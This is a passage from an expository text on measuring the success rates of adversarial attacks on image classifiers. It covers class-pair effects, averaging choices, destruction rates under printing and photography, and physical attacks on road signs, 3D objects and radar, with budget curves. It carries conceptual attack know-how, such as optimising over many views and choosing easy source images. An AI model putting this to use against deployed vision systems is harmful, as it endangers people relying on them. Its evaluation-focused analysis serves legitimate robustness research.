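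Non-random selection is a much greater danger than an unlucky draw. If a paper keeps only images the model classifies with high confidence, or only images from a few familiar classes, its rate can move by tens of points, as the table shows. Random sampling protects against this, as does publishing the list of images, which lets other researchers run their own attacks on the same ones.

### Source class and target class

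How easily an image can be attacked depends partly on its class. Papernot and colleagues broke down the 97.1% success rate of their digit attack by source class and target class. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. It was very hard to turn other digits into 1 or 7, and easy to turn them into 0, 8 or 9.

The matrix is not symmetric. A 1 is an easy source and a hard target, and an 8 is the reverse, so turning a 1 into an 8 should be easier than turning an 8 into a 1. An average hides such differences. If attacks always failed on two of the 90 source-target pairs of different digits and always succeeded on the other 88, the average success rate would still be 97.8%.

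When nearly every pair succeeds, the success rate can't tell an easy pair from one that only just stays within the budget. Papernot and colleagues therefore defined a "hardness" for each pair of source class s and target class t:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels that the attack changes to reach it. They estimated the integral by running the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. If the attack turns nearly all 9s into 8s by changing 2% of the pixels but needs 8% to turn them into 1s, the 9-to-1 pair has about four times the hardness, even though both success rates are near 100% under a limit of 14.5%.

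They also tracked the class probabilities during the attack. Hard pairs needed more change before the image left its source class, but the further change needed to reach the target was similar for all pairs. They link the difference between pairs to the network's greater confidence in some source classes. Ozbulak and colleagues found the same pattern for single photographs, with low transfer rates for images that were classified confidently before the attack.

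The effect of the source class can be much larger when attacks succeed less often. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, studied targeted transfer between models that share no classes. In their first test, they trained the surrogates on 15 broad classes, such as lizard and insect, and the target models on 15 others, such as snake and beetle. The surrogate has no "snake" class, so an attack meant to produce that label aims at a related class instead. The attacker chooses this class by running ordinary pictures from the surrogate's classes through the target model and noting which classes it tends to label as snakes. The lizard class worked well for this purpose.

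All clean images came from the target model's own classes, and the model classified them correctly before the attack. The success rate varied greatly with the class of the clean image.

| Target class | Average over clean classes | Easiest clean class | Hardest clean class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 56.5% | monkey, 84% | clothing, 32% |
| Beetle | 32.0% | terrier, 51% | fungus, 16% |

These figures are averages over six target models. No source class was the best for every target class: monkeys were the easiest to turn into snakes, but terriers were the easiest to turn into beetles. Researchers therefore can't correct for the source class with a single ranking from easy to hard, and have to examine pairs of source and target classes. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the same information to choose a promising starting image.

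The target class mattered too. For the same attack, the average success rate was 65.3% when the target was "large vehicle" and the surrogate aimed at small vehicles, but 13.7% when the target was "monkey" and the surrogate aimed at mustelids, the weasel family. The share of images that the target model misclassified in any way varied much less, from 75.8% to 63.4%. Most of the gap between these two targets therefore comes from which wrong class the model predicted, so an untargeted rate would have shown little of it. The effects may be this large only when the two models share no classes and success depends on finding a good substitute for the target. But any targeted rate averaged over classes depends on which classes are included.

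### Best, average and worst targets

A targeted attack on an image of a digit has nine possible targets, and a paper has to decide which of them to report. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define three options:

- In the average case, they pick the target at random from the wrong classes.
- In the best case, they attack towards every wrong class and report the one that was least difficult to reach.
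- In the worst case, they do the same and report the most difficult one.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. A best-case success means the attack succeeds for at least one of the K targets (any-of-K), and a worst-case success means it succeeds for all of them (all-of-K). The best case is close to an untargeted attack, which Carlini and Wagner describe as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to trying every target and keeping the closest result.

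They compared several versions of their own attack on 1,000 random cases. Each version searches for an image that minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for not reaching the target class. In one version, the penalty is the amount by which the highest probability among the other classes exceeds the target class's. Another version computes the same difference from the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. The table gives the results on digits for versions that use the same method to keep pixel values within the valid range.

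| Penalty based on | | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Success rate | 80% | 44% | 18% |
| Probabilities | Mean L2 change | 4.55 | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| Logits | Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logits | Mean L2 change | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

With the penalty on probabilities, the same attack on the same network has a success rate of 80%, 44% or 18%, depending only on the choice of target. With the penalty on logits, the success rate is 100% for every choice of target, and the target affects the size of the change instead, which triples from the best case to the worst. If Carlini and Wagner had set a budget between these sizes, such as an L2 change of 4, the success rate would again have depended on the target.

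The mean change in the second row falls as the targets get harder because Carlini and Wagner average only over successful attacks when the success rate is below 100%. In the worst case, the average covers only the 18% of images on which the attack reached every target. These are probably easy images that need only small changes. A mean change is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

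In the first row, the average success rate is 44%. If the nine targets for an image succeeded or failed independently at that rate, at least one would work for 1 − 0.56^9, or over 99%, of images, and all nine would work for 0.44^9, or less than 0.1%. The actual figures are 80% and 18%, so success must cluster by image. This attack reaches every target on some digits and none on others. Differences in difficulty between targets can't explain this, because if outcomes were independent, they would raise the first predicted figure and lower the second.

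With many classes, finding the best and worst cases takes a lot of computation, so on ImageNet Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random targets out of the 1,000 classes. The best and worst cases in such a sample are usually less extreme than the true ones across all 999 possible targets. They also note that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, the best-case attack needs no change for the other 20% of images.

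The appropriate case depends on what the attacker wants. The best case suits an attacker who gains from any error, and the worst case suits a claim that an attack can produce any output on demand. The average case describes an attacker who has no preference but still commits to one random class, which few real attackers do. Its main advantages are that it takes little compute to measure and treats all wrong classes alike. If the harm comes from one particular confusion, such as a car mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a paper should report the rate for that pair of classes, because none of the three cases measures it.

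### When one dog becomes another

Some of the errors that count as successes for an untargeted attack are very minor. ImageNet has 130 classes of dogs and their relatives, many of which an ordinary person could not tell apart. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which classes models assign to adversarial examples. They applied the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks to the 19,025 images and seven models of the source-image study and obtained 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred.

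In 71.1% of cases, the new label was a class that the target model had ranked second to fifth for the clean image, behind the correct class. The attacks pushed the surrogate towards a randomly chosen class, but the target model often predicted a class closely related to the true one.

Ozbulak and colleagues then used ImageNet's hierarchy of classes to count errors that stayed within a group. Of the transferring examples made from pictures of canines, 84.6% were classified as another canine. They note that larger groups naturally have higher figures, but size explains only a small part of this result, since random wrong labels would give about 13%. For felines, which have 13 classes, the figure is 51.3%, while random wrong labels would give about 1%.

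Their counts also allow a stricter success rate, which includes only errors where the predicted class is outside the group. Each image had 84 chances to transfer (2 attacks × 42 model pairs). Dividing the counts by the number of chances gives these rates.

| Group | Classes | Any wrong class | Wrong class outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 25.4% | 3.9% |
| Primates | 20 | 23.4% | 10.1% |
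| Felines | 13 | 14.5% | 7.1% |
| Birds | 59 | 13.8% | 3.9% |

Canines are the easiest of the four groups to attack under the usual rule, but they tie with birds as the hardest under the stricter one. Neither column is a neutral measure of vulnerability. The usual rate is high for canines partly because the models have many similar classes to confuse, and the stricter rate is low partly because a wrong label counts only if it falls outside the group's 130 classes.

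Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors "plausible misclassifications" and ask whether they should count as much as a misread road sign that causes an accident. The answer depends on whether the wrong label would lead to a different action, and therefore on how the classifier is used. The hierarchy alone can't settle this. Two mushrooms may be neighbours in any classification by appearance, yet one of them may be poisonous. Mistaking a dog for a cat does no harm if the program only has to detect whether an animal is on the road.

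A researcher who wants to discount harmless errors should therefore decide which classes count as equivalent before the experiment and report the ordinary rate as well. Otherwise, it's too easy to choose the grouping that makes the attack or the defence look better. Grouping can also raise a rate. In their targeted experiments, Inkawhich and colleagues had two classes of dog among their possible targets and counted either one as a success, reasoning that the attacker was aiming at the concept of a dog. This combined target had the highest targeted rate in that test, 69.2%, which isn't strictly comparable with rates for a single class.

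### Averaging over images or over classes

Two researchers with identical results for every image can report different rates, because there are two ways to average. Suppose a road-sign classifier correctly classifies 900 clean pictures of stop signs and 100 of yield signs. Attack X flips 90 of the stop signs and 80 of the yield signs, and attack Y flips 180 stop signs and 30 yield signs.

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
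|---|---|---|
| Stop signs (900) | 10% | 20% |
| Yield signs (100) | 80% | 30% |
| Average per image | 17% | 21% |
| Average per class | 45% | 25% |

The per-image average is the total number of flips divided by the total number of images, so stop signs get nine times the weight of yield signs. The per-class average is the mean of the classes' rates, so both signs count equally. Attack Y is stronger by the per-image average, but attack X is stronger by the per-class average.

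Both are special cases of a weighted mean. If w is the weight of a class and s is the attack success rate on it, then

overall rate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where the weights sum to 1

The average per image is suitable when the test set has a similar mix of classes to the one the attacker will face. If a third of the signs on a road are yield signs and the attacker picks signs at random, yield signs should have a weight of 1/3 and the other class 2/3, which gives attack X a rate of 33%. The average per class is useful when rare classes matter as much as common ones, but it is less precise because half of its weight comes from only 100 pictures. An attacker who can choose which sign to attack would choose yield signs, because attack X succeeds on 80% of them, and only the rates for each class show this.

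For targeted attacks, the same choice arises with pairs of classes. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector to shine patterns into a camera so that a classifier would mistake one of eight traffic signs for another, and they gave every pair equal weight. Their printed procedure skips the eight pairs in which both signs are the same but still divides by all 64, so even a perfect attack would score only 56/64, or 87.5%. They report 95% for a digital version of the attack, so they probably divided by 56, but anyone who follows the procedure as printed will get a rate an eighth too low.

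Restricting a balanced test set to correctly classified images can unbalance it. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the images that all seven models classify correctly, which left about 33 per class for birds but only 13 for snakes. Birds make up 5.9% of the classes and 10.2% of the remaining images, so they count nearly twice as much in an average over images as in an average over classes. The transfer rate for birds was below the average for all images (13.8% against 18.1%), so their extra weight slightly lowers the overall rate.

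## What happens when the attacked input is transformed?

In most of the experiments so far, the model received exactly the pixel values that the attacker computed. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control those values exactly. A camera photographs the sign from some distance and angle, and software crops and shrinks the photograph before the classifier receives it. Any of these transformations can undo the attack.

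Many attacks depend on small, exact differences between neighbouring pixels. A printer can't reproduce every colour, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a distant camera merges many points of the pattern into one pixel. A change of angle squeezes the pattern and shifts it relative to the pixel grid. Any of these can distort the attacker's change until it no longer works, while the object in the image, such as a stop sign, stays easy to recognise. A success rate therefore describes an attack under a particular set of transformations. A rate of 95% on photographs taken from straight ahead is weak evidence that the attack will work on photographs taken from the side.

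### The destruction rate

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced a measure of how many successful attacks a transformation undoes. Let C(X) be 1 if the classifier is right about image X and 0 if it is wrong, let X′ be the attacked version of X, and let T(X′) be the attacked version after the transformation. Then

destruction rate = Σ C(X) × (1 − C(X′)) × C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) × (1 − C(X′))

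where both sums run over all images. The first factor keeps images that the classifier gets right when clean, and the second keeps those that it gets wrong under attack. Together they make up the denominator, which is the number of successful attacks on stored files. The third factor, in the numerator only, picks out the images that the classifier gets right again after the transformation.

Take model A from the earlier example, which classified 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly and lost 600 of them to the attack. Suppose someone prints and photographs those 600 attacked images, and the model classifies 240 of the photographs correctly. The destruction rate is 240/600, or 40%. The other 360 are still wrong, so the conditional success rate falls from 75% to 360/800, or 45%. In general,

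success rate after transformation = success rate before × (1 − destruction rate)

This holds only if we ignore images on which the attack fails at first but succeeds after the transformation. The attack failed on 200 of model A's 800 images, and photographing them may make it succeed on some. If it succeeds on 30, the success rate after transformation is 390/800, or 49%, and the destruction rate is still 40%.

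The formula also doesn't account for errors that the transformation causes by itself. If model A misclassifies 80 of the 800 clean images after someone prints and photographs them, some of the 390 errors would probably have happened without an attack. To find out how many, a researcher has to print and photograph the clean images in the same way.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues photographed clean images as well as attacked ones. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with three methods. The fast method is the one-step fast gradient sign method, and the basic iterative method repeats it in many small steps. The least-likely-class method takes small steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the image. The researchers printed clean and attacked images side by side on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone,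 and cropped the images automatically using QR codes in the corners of each page.

The conditions were fairly mild. They held the phone by hand in normal indoor light and pointed it roughly straight at the page. If the software failed to find one of the QR codes, they discarded the photograph, which removed up to 10% of the images in an experiment.

For each method and perturbation budget, they used two sets of 102 images. They drew the first at random. For the second, they kept only images that the model classified correctly when clean but misclassified under attack, with the true class outside its top five predictions. The model also had to assign its prediction a probability of at least 0.8. The preselected set represents an attacker who can choose which image to display and first checks on a computer that the attack works. The table gives the results for a budget of 16 on the scale of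 0 to 255.

| Method | Images | Attacked file wrong | Attacked photo wrong | Clean photo wrong | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | random | 63.7% | 63.6% | 20.2% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | random | 71.6% | 51.0% | 27.1% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | random | 99.0% | 40.0% | 28.9% | 72.2% |
| Fast | preselected | 100% | 94.9% | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | preselected | 100% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 60.0% |
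| Least likely class | preselected | 100% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 87.5% |

When images are chosen at random, printing and photographing them reverses the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method is by far the strongest on stored files and the weakest on photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler patterns, which a camera destroys more easily. A researcher who compared the three attacks only on files would therefore misjudge which one works best on printed images.

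The destruction rate isn't enough on its own, as the first row also shows. The camera undid an eighth of the fast method's successes, yet the share of wrong answers barely changed, so the answers for about as many other images must have gone from right to wrong.

Preselection lowered the destruction rate of the fast method and raised that of both iterative methods at all four budgets tested (2, 4, 8 and 16). The individual figures are imprecise. For example, the 12.5% for the fast method comes from only about 50 images, so its difference from 5.1% could be due to chance. The pattern also depends on what counts as an error. If an attack counts as successful only when the true class drops out of the model's top five guesses, preselection raises the fast method's destruction rate at three of the four budgets, including from 40.0% to 70.8% at a budget of 8.

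For the iterative methods, Kurakin and colleagues were surprised that even the total share of misclassified photographs was lower on preselected images. They took this as a sign that very confident errors depend on patterns too delicate to survive being photographed. The results on clean photographs weaken that explanation, because random images include many that the model gets wrong anyway, and preselection removes most of them. After the clean error rate is subtracted, the basic iterative method adds 23.9 percentage points of error on random images and 33.3 on preselected ones, so by this measure preselection helped the attacker. For the least-likely-class method, the figures are 11.1 and 8.3 points, a small drop compared with the fall in total error from 40.0% to 12.5%.

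Some attacks had almost no effect at smaller budgets. At a budget of 4, the model got 24.2% of the least-likely-class photographs wrong, and 23.2% of the clean ones. Nearly all of the first figure is therefore ordinary error, though it would look like a modest success rate if reported alone.

To see which part of the process undoes the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler transformations to 1,000 image files, again at a budget of 16. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successes of the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% for the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative methods' successes, but no transformation undid all of them.

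Resistance to one transformation seems to carry over to others. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built attacks that work on average over many noisy copies of an image. They computed the attacks on one network, tested them on another, and measured destruction rates for rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression. The attacks withstood all four much better than ordinary ones did, although they were designed only for noise. A high destruction rate for standard attacks is therefore poor evidence that a camera protects a system, because an attacker can design attacks to withstand the camera's effects on the image.

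### Road signs from a moving car

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put posters and stickers on road signs to make a classifier read them as other signs. They designed each pattern to work across a collection of real photographs and simulated changes of view. Their success rate has the control for bad photographs built in. Let c be a photograph of the clean sign from a given distance and angle, and A(c) a photograph of the attacked sign from the same distance and angle. Let f be the classifier, y the true class and y* the target class. Then

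attack success rate = number of views with f(A(c)) = y* and f(c) = y / number of views with f(c) = y

A view counts only if the classifier classifies the clean sign correctly from the same position. Suppose a researcher photographs both signs from 15 positions, and the classifier is correct on the clean sign from 12. If it classifies the attacked sign as the target from 9 of those 12, the success rate is 75%. The other three positions are excluded. The destruction rate requires only that the model classify the clean file correctly before any transformation, so a photograph too poor for any classifier can still count toward it.

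In the laboratory, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They had trained the two classifiers they tested, LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN mainly on German ones. For the field test, they filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

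| Attack | Classifier | Read as target (15 views) | Wrong in any way (15 views) | Read as target, from car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 (100%) | 15 | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 (100%) | 15 | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on stop sign | LISA-CNN | 10 (67%) | 11 | not tested |
| Poster over right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 11 (73%) | 15 | not tested |
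| Abstract stickers on stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 12 (80%) | 13 | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN classified the clean signs correctly from every position and in every frame, so the formula's condition excluded none of its results. These high rates are good evidence that a fixed pattern can still work after large changes in viewpoint, which the printed-page experiment did not test.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Each laboratory rate comes from 15 views of a single pattern on a single kind of sign, so one view changes the rate by 6.7 points. Eykholt and colleagues don't give the number of video frames. A rate of 84.8% requires at least 33 frames (28 successes), but 87.5% could come from as few as 8 (7 successes). Even a large number of frames would come from only a few drives towards one sign, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

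The rate also depends on which positions the researchers chose. The graffiti-like stickers failed from five positions, four at 5 feet and one at 10 feet. They never failed at 15 feet and beyond. The overall rate of 67% is low mainly because five of the 15 positions are at 5 feet. Weighting the seven distances equally would raise it to 84%. A sticker on a coffee mug showed the opposite pattern with Inception v3. It succeeded from 10 of 14 positions, and all four failures were at 24 inches or more, towards the far end of the range.

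Cropping also transforms the input. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand to match the pictures they had used to design the attack. When they cropped partly at random instead, keeping most or all of the sign in the picture, the targeted success rate for the abstract stickers fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label to 90% and 100% of the signs, respectively. A car has to find and crop the sign by itself, so the lower figures are probably closer to what an attacker could expect.

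### Expectation over transformation

A standard attack looks for a perturbation that fools the model on one image. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) instead look for one that fools it on average over a distribution of transformations, such as rotations and changes of lighting. They call this method expectation over transformation. At each step of the search, they sample new transformations and adjust the perturbation to raise the average log-probability of the target class over that sample, with a penalty for visible change.

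The measure of success follows the same idea. For an attacked image or object x′ and a distribution of transformations T, they define

adversariality = probability that the classifier assigns t(x′) to the target class, when t is drawn at random from T

They estimate it as the share of sampled views that the classifier assigns to the target. They attacked Inception v3 in all the tests and picked the target classes at random.

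| Test | Attacked items | Views of each | Target class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 3D objects, simulated | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle (target: rifle) | 1 | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball (target: espresso) | 1 | 100 | 59% | 10% |

The 200 simulated objects are ten 3D models with 20 target classes each. In some of the remaining views, the classifier chose a different wrong class, often one close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle. The untargeted success rate would therefore be 98% for the turtle and 90% for the baseball.

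Each of these rates applies to a particular distribution of transformations, T. For flat images, T includes rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, and for 3D objects it includes any rotation. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider distribution generally requires a larger change to the object, and that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. An attacker can raise the rate by narrowing T or allowing a more visible pattern, so 96.4% and 83.4% do not show that flat images are easier to attack than 3D objects under equal conditions.

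The researchers photographed the two printed objects while walking around them and moving them up and down, so the photographs are not a random sample from any stated distribution, and the researchers avoid calling them "random". Two objects are also too few to support a general rate for printed objects. The photographs do show that adversarial printed objects exist and work from most viewpoints, since the classifier recognised the unaltered prints every time.

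Unlike Eykholt and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues count every view, even if the classifier would have misclassified the clean object from the same position. In simulation, the classifier was right about only 70.0% of the transformed clean images and 68.8% of the clean 3D views. These errors have a limited effect on the measured success of a targeted attack, because clean views were classified as the randomly chosen target only about once in 10,000 times. Dropping the 30% of misclassified views from the flat-image test would put the success rate between 94.9% and 100%. For an untargeted attack, a 30% error rate on clean views would be a serious problem.

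### A finding to the contrary

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, concluded that physical attacks would rarely be a problem for a self-driving car. They tested YOLO, a detector, which locates objects in a scene as well as naming them. They attacked 100 pictures of stop signs with three standard methods, printed clean and attacked signs on A4 paper, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. An attack counted as a success if YOLO no longer detected the stop sign.

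They report destruction rates and print the formula of Kurakin and colleagues, but the rates don't fit it. YOLO detected only 11 of the 100 clean signs as cropped files, so the formula's denominator can be at most 11, and no fraction with a denominator that small rounds to 32%, one of the published rates. All the rates fit if the denominator is instead the number of clean signs that YOLO detected in photographs, which was 65 from 0.5 metres and 28 from 1.5 metres. Eykholt and colleagues restrict their denominator in the same way. If this reading is right, subtracting each destruction rate from 100% gives a success rate comparable in form with theirs.

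| Attack on YOLO | Destruction rate, 0.5 m | Destruction rate, 1.5 m | Implied success rate, 0.5 m | Implied success rate, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 78% | 82% | 22% | 18% |
| Iterative | 32% | 86% | 68% | 14% |
| L-BFGS (a search for a small change) | 51% | 93% | 49% | 7% |

The iterative attack worked on about two thirds of the signs at close range, but on only one in seven from three times as far away. Lu and colleagues then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards them with a camera taking two frames per second. The detector recognised nearly all the attacked signs. It mistook one for a sports ball in two frames, which Lu and colleagues attributed to low resolution and ordinary error.

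Distance doesn't explain why Lu and colleagues' results differ so much from those of Eykholt and colleagues. A stop sign is about 76 centimetres wide and a sheet of A4 about 21, so if the printed sign fills the width of the page, 0.5 and 1.5 metres correspond to roughly 6 and 18 feet from a real sign. Both are well inside the range where the stickers and posters worked. The definition of success doesn't explain the difference either, because Lu and colleagues used a looser one. They counted any failure to detect the sign, while the road-sign formula counts only one particular wrong answer.

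The difference between classifying and detecting signs explains more. Eykholt and colleagues gave their classifiers a cropped sign, and the targeted success rate dropped when the crop varied. Attacking a detector is harder, and Lu and colleagues admit that their method was not ideal for it, because much of the attack was directed at outputs unrelated to the stop sign. As a check, they also computed attacks on a sign classifier, but according to the caption to their results, they ran all the evaluations with YOLO, which is a detector. The classifier attacks were therefore tested only on a different model, and their failure there doesn't show that a camera protects the classifier itself.

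The studies probably differ most in how their attacks were designed. Lu and colleagues used methods that optimise a pattern for one fixed image, while the two groups with high success rates optimised over many views. No experiment changed the attack, the model and the task one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions, and the turtle and the stop signs show that this is possible for classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues also report that an improved version of their attack fools YOLO. The evidence from Lu and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their title makes, namely that the standard attacks of the time were unreliable against one detector when the distance varied.

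### One view, any view or every view

A physical attack produces many results for one object, and researchers can combine them into one rate in several ways. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures of an attacked sign, and each picture fools the classifier with probability 0.6, independently of the others.

- The mean over views is 60%.
- The chance that at least one view succeeds is 1 − 0.4^10, or over 99.9%.
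- The chance that all ten succeed is 0.6^10, or 0.6%.

These are the any-of-K and all-of-K rates from earlier, with views in place of target classes. The right choice depends on how the system uses its pictures. The any-of-K rate suits a door that opens as soon as one frame shows a recognised face, because an intruder needs only one success. The all-of-K rate suits a car that brakes whenever a single frame shows a stop sign, because the attacker has to succeed in every frame. The mean suits a system that takes one picture from a random position.

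Eykholt et al. and Lu et al. both assume an intermediate case, in which the car takes a majority vote over its frames. If the attack has a 0.6 probability of success in each of ten independent views, it has a 63% chance of winning at least six. With 100 views, it wins a majority about 97% of the time, because a vote over many frames magnifies any advantage. If the probability were 0.4, more frames would help the defender instead.

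In practice, an attack's results from different views of the same sign are not independent, and this can matter more than the mean. Suppose that 60% of attacked signs fool the classifier from every position and the other 40% from none. The mean success rate is still 60%, and so are the rates for at least one view, for a majority of views and for all views. If a paper reports only the mean over all signs and views, readers cannot tell this case from the independent one.

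The simulated 3D objects of Athalye and colleagues lie between the two extremes. Their adversariality has a mean of 83.4% and a standard deviation of 21.7 points. If every object had the same true rate, sampling 100 views of each would produce a standard deviation of only about 3.7 points, so most of the spread comes from differences between the objects. Some fooled the classifier from nearly every viewpoint, while a minority fooled it much less often.

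Views of a single object can also be correlated, as they were for the graffiti-like stickers. A car approaching that sign would misclassify it from 15 feet or more, then classify it mostly correctly at 5 feet. If the car took a vote over several frames, the attack would succeed on the early frames but fail on the last few. Eykholt and colleagues list the result for each position, so readers can work out the success rate under whichever rule their own system uses.

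### When the attacker doesn't know the angle

The choice of views still causes large differences in recent work. Lemeire and colleagues use metal reflectors to mislead a radar classifier of vehicles. They point out that earlier physical attacks on radar images assumed an attacker who knows the radar's exact viewing angle, and that those studies optimised and tested each attack only at that angle. To avoid this assumption, Lemeire and colleagues place four reflectors so that at least one faces the radar from any side. They optimise the arrangement on images taken about every 10 degrees around the vehicle and test it on the remaining images.

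| What the attacker knows about the angle | Reflectors | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact angle | 1 | 99.2% |
| Within 45 degrees | 1 | 47.3% |
| Nothing | 3 | 40.7% |
| Nothing | 4 | 69.1% |
| Nothing | 8 | 82.2% |

With one reflector, the success rate falls from 99.2% when the attacker knows the exact angle to 47.3% when the attacker knows it only to within 45 degrees. Part of this fall comes from the test method. The exact-angle test used the same image to optimise and evaluate the attack, while the 47.3% covers all views within the 45 degrees. The 99.2% is therefore closer to a measure of how well the optimiser fits one image than to a prediction of success on a new one.

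The success rates in the table depend on the number of reflectors and the number of views used to design the attack, as well as on what the attacker knows about the angle. An attacker who knows nothing about the angle succeeds more often with four reflectors than one who knows it roughly does with one. When Lemeire and colleagues spaced the training images 90 degrees apart instead of 10, the rate for four reflectors dropped from 69.1% to 37.0%.

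They decline to compare their rates with those of earlier physical attacks on radar images. They argue that digital attacks can share a perturbation budget, but physical attacks differ in what the attacker may place in the scene and in how the simulation turns the scene into an image. They add that an unrealistic simulation can produce a very high rate. Their own results also come from a simulation, which leaves out cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector and so may overstate the range of angles each reflector covers.

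## Does the rate measure the attack, the model or the budget?

A success rate of 40% can mean that the attack is weak, that the model is robust, or that the researchers allowed only a tiny change to the image (the perturbation budget). To separate these explanations, a researcher has to vary the attack, the model or the budget while keeping the other two fixed. The budget is the easiest to vary.

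### The curve of success against budget

Suppose two attacks on the same digit classifier have the following success rates as the L-infinity budget grows, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 25% | 40% | 52% | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Attack B | 5% | 15% | 40% | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Attack A leads by 12 points at a budget of 4, but attack B leads by 15 at a budget of 8. Two papers that each test a different one of these budgets will rank the attacks differently, and both will be correct. *CANARY*, which describes a platform for testing image classifiers, adds that a single measurement at an arbitrary budget can't show whether the attack has reached its full performance.

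Attack A also has a fault that is visible only in the curve. Its success rate levels off at 64%, even though attack B finds changes within a budget of 32 that fool the model on every image. With no limit on the budget, any attack should succeed, if only by replacing the picture of a 0 with a picture of a 7. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise researchers to extend the curve until it reaches 100%, and they treat an unbounded attack that falls short as a sign that it was applied incorrectly.

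Some points on the curve follow from arithmetic. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The model must give them all the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%, whatever the defence. For handwritten digits, Carlini and colleagues also note that the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar one with a different label is less than 9. Any claim that a defence protects typical digits at larger distances must be wrong.

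An unbounded attack should always succeed, so the size of the change it needs is a more useful measure than its success rate. These sizes also give the success rate at every budget. If an attack needs changes of 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5 to fool a model on five images, its success rate is 40% at a budget of 1, 80% at 2 and 100% at 4. An attack that works within a fixed budget must be run separately at each budget, or repeated on each image to find the smallest budget that succeeds.

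Real attacks can change rank as the budget changes. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, compared attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary between classes, cut the model's accuracy steeply with almost no L2 change but never brought it below 1%. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy more gradually but got it below 1% at about a quarter of the largest budget. When 192 L2 attacks were ranked by the budget they needed to get below 1%, Carlini–Wagner came 69th and DeepFool came 136th, with its budget counted as infinite because it never reached that level. An attacker restricted to very small changes would still have done better with DeepFool.

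### Steps, restarts, queries and time

Most attacks on images work in steps. At each step, the attack calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and then changes the pixels accordingly. If the attack stops too soon, the success rate is too low. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but they also cite a case that took a million. Their test for convergence is to double the number of steps and check that the success rate doesn't rise.

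An attack can also restart from a different random point near the clean image, in case the first search gets stuck. Counting an attack on an image as successful if any restart fools the model gives an any-of-K rate, so ten restarts and one restart produce different figures for the same attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying random starts at least once to check whether they change the results, and mention earlier work that found ten or more random starts effective.

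A black-box attacker has a budget of queries to the model, and Carlini and colleagues say that such attacks can need more than 100,000. The model's owner can limit or charge for queries, so a cap on them can be a realistic part of the threat model. A white-box attacker takes steps on a private computer, and few attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low cap on steps usually reflects the researcher's patience rather than a limit on any real attacker.

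Sheatsley and colleagues combine the size of the change and the computing time in one budget:

budget used = distance + θ × time

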